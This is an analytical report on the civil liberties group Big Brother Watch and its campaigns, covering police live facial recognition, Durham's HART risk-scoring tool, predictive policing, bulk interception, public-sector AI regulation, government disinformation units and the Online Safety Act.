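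The judges thought it significant that Squires had not named any specific safeguard missing from the policy. In the Bridges case he had named several, such as requiring a real probability that wanted people would be at the location and limiting watchlists to "serious criminals at large", but neither court in that case thought the law required them. Big Brother Watch now wants similar limits in an Act. Since judges have declined to read such limits into human rights law, the group needs Parliament to provide them.

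The judges' reasoning about the size of watchlists is open to question. Squires complained that someone who lives and offends in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. The judges replied that once a watchlist can locate some people, adding other names does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by. A longer watchlist does not make the scan itself more intrusive, but it does produce more false alerts, as the laboratory figures quoted in the judgment show.

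### What the ruling left open

William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing for the media law blog Inforrm, criticised the claim as surprisingly narrow. The court did not decide whether the Met's use of LFR is necessary. It heard so little about race that it described the discrimination argument as "faintly asserted". It accepted that the Met may have used the same watchlist in different places, but treated that as a matter of how the force applies its policy. It also refused to speculate about permanent cameras like those in Croydon.

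Page is right about the gaps, but not all of them were missed opportunities. The Bridges ruling made a proportionality argument unlikely to succeed in the High Court, and a court deciding whether a written policy is clear will rarely examine individual deployments. The omission of the equality duty is harder to understand, because Bridges had won on it.

Big Brother Watch said on the day of the judgment that Thompson would seek to appeal, and began raising money for it. In May, Page still described the appeal as planned. Appeals normally stay within the arguments made in the lower court, so a win would probably force the Met to tighten its rules on where it uses LFR. It would be unlikely to limit LFR to the most serious cases, which is what Carlo wants.

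### From consultation to bill

Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, announced in July 2025 that the government would create a legal framework for police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) opened on 4 December and closed on 12 February 2026. Before it closed, Cooper's successor, Shabana Mahmood, announced the expansion of live facial recognition across England and Wales. Big Brother Watch (2026) called it "especially egregious" to do this during the consultation. The complaint is fair, because ministers had already decided that police should use the technology much more while they were still consulting on when police should use it.

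Computer Weekly reported that the King's Speech in May included the framework in a Police Reform Bill. Big Brother Watch, Liberty and ten other organisations replied with a joint statement of the minimum protections they wanted. The Home Office had promised to answer the consultation within 12 weeks but took until 4 November.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) sets out what it calls high-level proposals to give police and other public bodies specific powers and duties when using facial recognition and similar technologies, and to merge the existing oversight roles into one independent body. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the framework would apply in England and Wales and cover law enforcement and some safeguarding work. The Home Office received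 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion.

The table compares the Home Office announcement published that day with the demands in Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026):

| Issue | What the group asked for | Home Office announcement |
|---|---|---|
| When police may use LFR | Specific intelligence links a suspect to the place, and other methods have failed | Officers believe wanted people could be present, and the use is proportionate |
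| Offences | A short list in the Act | No list; a legal code will set standards for police |
| Approval | A judge or independent authority, beforehand | No outside approval mentioned |
| Watchdog | One regulator that can demand information, set testing standards and seek injunctions | One regulator that advises on standards and, in extreme cases, can seek injunctions |
| Bias | Testing standards set by the regulator | Rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex or race |
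| Businesses | No mass use in places open to the public | A separate legal code |

The two sides disagree most about when police may use the cameras, and least about the watchdog. The word "could" makes the government's test very easy to pass. According to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's figures, an average Met deployment identifies roughly nine people from a watchlist of about 15,500. With a list that long, an officer could honestly believe that someone on it might be in almost any busy street. The third purpose in the Met's own policy is stricter, because it requires intelligence that a particular person is likely to be there. The bill may be worded more tightly than the press release, but an Act that adopted the government's test as it stands would rule out few of the Met's current deployments.

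As an example of the limits on live facial recognition, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in TechRadar's *Civil liberty groups say the UK police's live facial recognition tech* that she would not expect police to use it to find her over an unpaid parking fine. The Met's list of hotspot offences already excludes parking.

An Act could also make the group's work in court harder. Judges can quash a police policy, but under the Human Rights Act they can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, which leaves it in force. Campaigners could still challenge particular deployments as disproportionate. But if the Act gave police broad powers in clear language, the argument that succeeded in Bridges and failed in Thompson would be of little use.

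William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed the proposals on 17 November. But the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also lists what they leave unclear: which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough resources. The split between Act and code matters a great deal to Big Brother Watch, because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than an Act. Webster had also seen differences in practice between forces at recent deployments, which supports the case for national rules.

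In April, Big Brother Watch called the promise of a law encouraging but objected to the expansion that came with it. By 20 November, Big Brother Watch (2026) was protesting about the Met's handheld trial, which had started before Parliament had a bill to debate. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened its own inquiry on 25 November.

### Facial recognition in shops

Big Brother Watch also takes up cases of mistaken identity in shops, which a law covering only public bodies would leave out. The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, so a shopper wrongly flagged by a private system could not bring a claim like Thompson's against the shop and would have to rely mainly on data protection law. When the regulator found that the supplier Facewatch had broken that law, it only gave advice.

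Shops also choose people for their watchlists differently. The Met can list a suspected thief only if its officers are looking for that person. The woman who was put on a shop's watchlist over 39 pence worth of paracetamol had no such protection. A match can have serious consequences even without an arrest, because the shop can search or ban the person, as happened at Home Bargains.

In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page argued that the consultation focused too narrowly on law enforcement, and that police and private users should meet consistent standards. The government's plan for a separate business code partly addresses this. The government says it wants shops to use the technology responsibly and in a way that complements police work, whereas Big Brother Watch wants to ban partnerships in which private firms run searches for the police. Webster asked how anyone would enforce compliance in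 the commercial sector, and the Home Office announcement describes injunctions only against police forces.

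## What does the group say about police algorithms, state surveillance, AI regulation and online safety?

Big Brother Watch bases most of its other campaigns on the same objection it makes to facial recognition, that the state processes data about a great many people and uses software to pick out a few, under rules that Parliament has barely debated. In its work on online safety, it also argues that laws against harmful content also suppress lawful speech.

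### Durham's risk scores

Cambridge criminologists installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) at Durham Constabulary in mid-2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. HART predicted whether a person under arrest would commit an offence over the next two years. "High risk" meant a new serious offence, "moderate" a less serious one and "low" none. Only people rated moderate could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme, and they avoided prosecution if they completed it.

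Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that the developers trained HART on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. It used 34 facts about each person, mostly their criminal history but also their age, gender and postcode. The software ran these through 509 decision trees, each of which voted for one of the three categories. When the developers tested it on nearly 15,000 custody events from 2013 that were not in the training data, it was right 62.8% of the time. Of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, it had rated only 52.7% as high risk.

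The developers also considered it worse to miss a future violent offender than to rate a harmless person as dangerous, so they designed HART to avoid the first mistake even if it made more of the second. Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham Police* (2018) criticised this trade-off. Anyone wrongly rated high risk lost the chance to join Checkpoint.

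Big Brother Watch's main discovery, published in *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018), was that one of HART's two postcode predictors came from Mosaic, a marketing product from the credit-checking company Experian that sorts British households into 66 types. One type was "Asian Heritage", whose members, if they had jobs, were "generally in low paid routine occupations". Experian built the types from data that included names linked to ethnicity, benefit claims, exam results and gas bills. Durham had left race out of HART's predictors, but Mosaic could bring it back indirectly. The report did not establish how much weight HART gave to Mosaic or whether Mosaic had changed anyone's rating.

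Durham replied that Mosaic was one variable in an early model and that the custody sergeant always made the final decision. Big Brother Watch doubted that sergeants would often overrule software designed to catch people they might miss. Neither side had good evidence of how often they did. Officers who made their own predictions agreed with HART only 55.5% of the time, but that doesn't show how often they overruled it after seeing its rating.

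Durham dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the exposé, according to Big Brother Watch (2019), which learned this through a long freedom of information dispute and counted the decision as a win. The force had already planned to remove one of the two postcode predictors, but the WIRED article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* identified that predictor as the first four characters of the postcode, not Mosaic. If WIRED was right, the group has a good claim to credit for Mosaic's removal.

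Durham police kept using HART. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that in a trial on people arrested in 2016 and 2017, HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* compared that with flipping a coin. The comparison is unfair, because a random guess among three categories would be right only a third of the time. Still, someone who always guessed the most common category might have done about as well as HART. Durham said it stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep it up to date and properly overseen. By then HART had assessed about 12,200 people, and roughly 15% of its ratings were high risk.

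### Predicting where crime will happen

Other tools make predictions about places rather than people. From 2013 to 2018, Kent Police used PredPol, which treated crimes like earthquakes that could be followed by "aftershocks" nearby. It used the type, place and time of past offences to make its predictions. Kent then scrapped it, and a superintendent said it had been "challenging" to show that it reduced crime, according to Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)*. Four other forces, including the Met, had tried PredPol or something similar.

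The group's main worry about both kinds of tool is a feedback loop, which HART's own developers had described. Police send more officers to an area that the software rates as risky, so they make more arrests there, and the next version of the software learns from those arrests. How serious this is depends on the data, because extra patrols find more people carrying drugs but don't make residents report more burglaries. The choice of data will also matter for the AI crime map of England and Wales that ministers announced in 2025 and want running by 2030.

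Big Brother Watch is less definite about predictive policing than about facial recognition. It has "serious concerns" about AI risk assessments in criminal justice, and in 2018 it asked Parliament to guarantee that humans make decisions affecting people's rights. In 2024 it told MPs that some government uses of AI should be banned, but its only example was live facial recognition. Fair Trials, by contrast, wants to ban predictive policing tools altogether.

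### Bulk interception and the Strasbourg judgment

The case behind the group's best-known court victory began in 2013, more than four years before Carlo became director. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, Big Brother Watch, English PEN, the Open Rights Group and the German computer scientist Constanze Kurz took the UK to the European Court of Human Rights. The court joined their case with two others, and its Grand Chamber ruled on 25 May 2021 in *Big Brother Watch and Others v United Kingdom*.

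The case was mainly about bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency taps the cables that carry internet traffic instead of targeting a known suspect. The court divided the process into four stages: the agency collects communications and the data about them, runs automated searches using "selectors" such as an email address, has analysts read some of what the searches find, and keeps, uses or shares the results. The court held that the intrusion on privacy grows with each stage, so safeguards have to cover all of them.

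The court found that British law at the time lacked three safeguards. A minister approved warrants, rather than someone independent of the government. Warrant applications did not describe the kinds of selectors the agency would use. Analysts did not need prior internal approval for selectors tied to an identifiable person. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material.

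But the judges called bulk interception vitally important for identifying threats to national security and left states wide discretion over whether to use it. They also rejected the complaint about how Britain received intelligence from foreign agencies. Big Brother Watch therefore won on the safeguards, without establishing that mass surveillance is always disproportionate. The Court of Appeal took much the same approach to facial recognition in the Bridges case.

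The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had already replaced the old law, so the practical effect was smaller than the headlines suggested. Under that Act, both a minister and a judicial commissioner have to approve a bulk warrant. The government changed the Act in 2023 to better protect journalists' material.

### Automated decisions, welfare and AI law

The UK Government's *AI regulation* (2023) proposed principles for existing regulators to apply to AI and a new central body to coordinate them, but no AI Act. Big Brother Watch and some 30 other organisations and individuals signed a reply, Public Law Project's *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper* (2023), which dealt with AI in public authorities. The signatories wanted a law requiring officials to tell people when software had helped to make an important decision about them, and to list each tool on a public register with a risk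 assessment. They also wanted a specialist regulator able to audit the tools, public consultation before deployment, and a ban on uses that threaten fundamental rights.

Big Brother Watch told the Commons Public Accounts Committee much the same in May 2024, and added that the government should pass such a law "before considering whether to adopt" AI in the public sector. Taken literally, that would have delayed programs for sorting letters as well as those for scoring benefit claimants, although the group accepted in its submission that many kinds of AI could be useful.

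In the same evidence, Big Brother Watch also opposed the Conservatives' Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. Data protection law then prohibited fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, with some exceptions. The bill would have allowed most such decisions and restricted only a few. It did not pass before the 2024 election, but Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made much the same change. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, ministers rely on people's rights to be told about the decision, challenge it and have a human intervene.

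Those rights help people who know that software made the decision and have time to contest it. Big Brother Watch is right to worry about everyone else, particularly benefit claimants. But neither the old rule nor the new one would have covered HART, since a sergeant made the final decision. The 2023 principles are more useful in such cases because they also apply to software that supports a decision.

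The group's 2021 report "Poverty Panopticon" found that councils had used algorithms to give about 540,000 benefit applicants fraud risk scores without telling them. The group later campaigned against a plan to make banks search customers' accounts for signs of benefit fraud or error, using criteria supplied by the Department for Work and Pensions. The plan would have affected nearly 23 million people, and the group told MPs that using algorithms to scan so many accounts was very likely to produce mistakes. It also said a wrongful investigation could leave someone without money for food or heating. The group could not give an error rate because the system did not yet exist.

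The government argues that the checks find overpayments that claimants' own declarations miss, and that a human decides what to do about each one. After the first attempt to introduce the checks fell with the data bill, Labour revived them in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, initially for universal credit, pension credit, and employment and support allowance.

Neither the joint principles nor the 2024 evidence takes a position on the safety of the most advanced AI models, such as whether they could help someone build a weapon or act outside human control. The evidence approvingly quotes a 2023 committee report that compared AI to "other technologies", in which humans instruct a tool and use what it produces. That is a reasonable description of a benefits algorithm but a poor one of the AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks largely by themselves.

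### "Ministry of Truth"

Big Brother Watch's 2023 report "Ministry of Truth" examined government units that looked for disinformation online during the pandemic, including the Counter Disinformation Unit, a Cabinet Office team and military analysts. The group found that these units had also monitored criticism of government policy, some of it by opposition politicians. One contractor, Logically, had included criticism of ministers in its "disinformation reports". The Counter Disinformation Unit could flag posts to social media companies, which removed about 90% of what it flagged during the pandemic.

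The group calls this extra-judicial censorship. The companies were free to refuse. Without seeing the posts, outsiders can't tell whether the 90% removal rate means that the companies deferred to officials or that officials mostly flagged posts that clearly broke the companies' rules.

Ministers say the unit, now called the National Security Online Information Team, analyses attempts by foreign states to manipulate online debate. Its internal policy, which the group obtained, sets a broader remit that includes "public safety". During the riots of August 2024, the unit emailed TikTok about "concerning narratives" that police were treating some groups more leniently than others. Officials had good reason to watch social media during a riot, but the email was about a domestic argument over policing, which supports the group's complaint that the unit's remit is too loose.

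Big Brother Watch's *Britain's Free Speech Problem* (2026) says the team's flags are "rising again", but its own figures don't support this. The team flagged 785 items in 2021, 35 in 2023 after the exposé, 180 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. It has also stopped flagging posts by politicians and journalists. Two parliamentary committees have asked for stronger oversight, but the government has not accepted this. Big Brother Watch's report warned against a central anti-disinformation body, and the group says the government announced a National Centre for Information Defence later the same month.

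### The Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes online services assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and protect children from some legal content. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography, or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, have had to use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global turnover, whichever is greater.

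Big Brother Watch called the bill a "censors' charter". It expected companies facing such fines to block too much, and objected to making adults prove their age to read lawful material. It also opposed letting Ofcom require companies to scan private messages for child abuse images. On services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, this would probably mean scanning everyone's messages on their own phones. Child safety groups answer that encryption also hides abusers. Ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom would use the power only where scanning was technically feasible.

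In its 2026 report, the group gives many examples of overblocking. X put Goya's painting *Saturn Devouring His Son* behind an age check. On Reddit, the group found age checks on a BBC story about an air strike in Lebanon, a photograph of a paper cut, and a request for ideas for a care package for a friend with prostate cancer. Reddit had reused its "not safe for work" label, which covers much more than the Act does. The group searched a year of posts from eight large Reddit forums, partly to find out what proportion carried the label, but the report's text gives no percentage, so the examples show that overblocking happens but not how common it is. The group also says that people must provide "their ID" to see such posts, though elsewhere in the report it acknowledges that a face scan can be enough.

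Its evidence on small forums is stronger. Ofcom's three blank risk assessment templates total almost 100 pages. Dads With Kids, a forum for single and separated fathers with more than 2,600 members, closed in March 2025 and blamed the Act. The group's largest figure, about 300 forums, comes from one decision by Dee Kitchen, who ran the platform that hosted them all. Volunteer lawyers told Kitchen that the forums could probably comply, but that it would cost tens of thousands of pounds. Only two or three survive in close to their original form.

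Nadine Dorries, who introduced the bill in the Commons as culture secretary, wrote the report's foreword. She defends the bill's original aim of protecting children from grooming, pornography and content about suicide, but says MPs distorted it by adding pet projects.

Ofcom says the age checks are working. Its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. According to *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026), also from Ofcom, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites now check ages and another ten block British users. In a study that tracked what children aged 8 to 14 did online, 8% visited a pornography site, and half of those children reached only sites with checks. Most visits (87%) lasted under 30 seconds.

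Ofcom takes the short visits as a sign that the checks deter children. It also acknowledges that the children may have been moving quickly between sites to find one without a check, which search engines make easy. A third of the first-page results in its Google test, and 54% on Bing, led to pornography sites with no protection. The checks do stop some children from entering sites that use them, but it is still unclear how much less pornography children see overall.

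The child safety charity Internet Matters also found early progress, according to ESCB's *Online Safety Act Report 2026* (2026), but children still come across harmful content and many families think the checks are easy to get round. In a survey summarised in CyberMaterial's *UK Online Safety Act effectiveness*, about a third of children admitted they had recently got round them. Ofcom thinks evasion is low but warns that children may under-report it.

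Ofcom's results and the group's complaints mostly concern different services. The seven companies that Ofcom says it has fined over age checks all ran adult sites, so a hamster forum has little reason to expect a ruinous fine. But its owner still has to do the paperwork, and Parliament could reduce that burden for small, low-risk forums without changing the age checks on pornography.

Age checks are about to spread. In June 2026 the government announced that it would ban under-16s from certain social media services, and it expects to bring the ban in by spring 2027. Big Brother Watch says this will force all 68 million internet users in Britain to prove their age. That is an exaggeration, because people who don't use those services won't need to. But Ofcom has told the companies that guessing users' ages from their behaviour will not be good enough to enforce the ban, which means many adults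 who use the services can expect a more intrusive check.

### Arrests for messages, and the 2026 campaign

*Britain's Free Speech Problem* also counts at least 62,199 arrests for communications offences between 2021 and 2025, and 12,292 convictions. The group asks whether police use arrest too readily against controversial speech. The offences include grossly offensive posts, menacing messages and persistent harassment, which the report doesn't separate. The convictions figure leaves out Scotland and Northern Ireland.

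The "postcode lottery" described in the report partly reflects differences in how forces work. Cumbria made 43 times as many arrests per head as Staffordshire, which had the lowest arrest rate in the country. But Staffordshire charged far more people than it arrested, and its charge rate was slightly above the national average. Cumbria's charge rate was still about two and a half times Staffordshire's, and people in Cumbria seem much more likely to spend time in a cell over a message.

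Some individual cases are harder to explain away. In January 2026 police arrested the campaigner Peter Tatchell over a placard that read "Globalise the intifada", followed directly by "Non-violent resistance". His bail conditions kept him away from Palestine-related protests for about three months, until a court lifted them. Police then dropped the case.

The group wants an independent national review of all the laws that affect free speech. It wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 to ask for one, and put up posters across the London Underground, according to Big Brother Watch's *New polling highlights UK’s “censorship crisis”* (2026). A review could start by having police forces record what kind of message led to each arrest, which would show how many of the 62,199 arrests were for opinions and how many were for threats.
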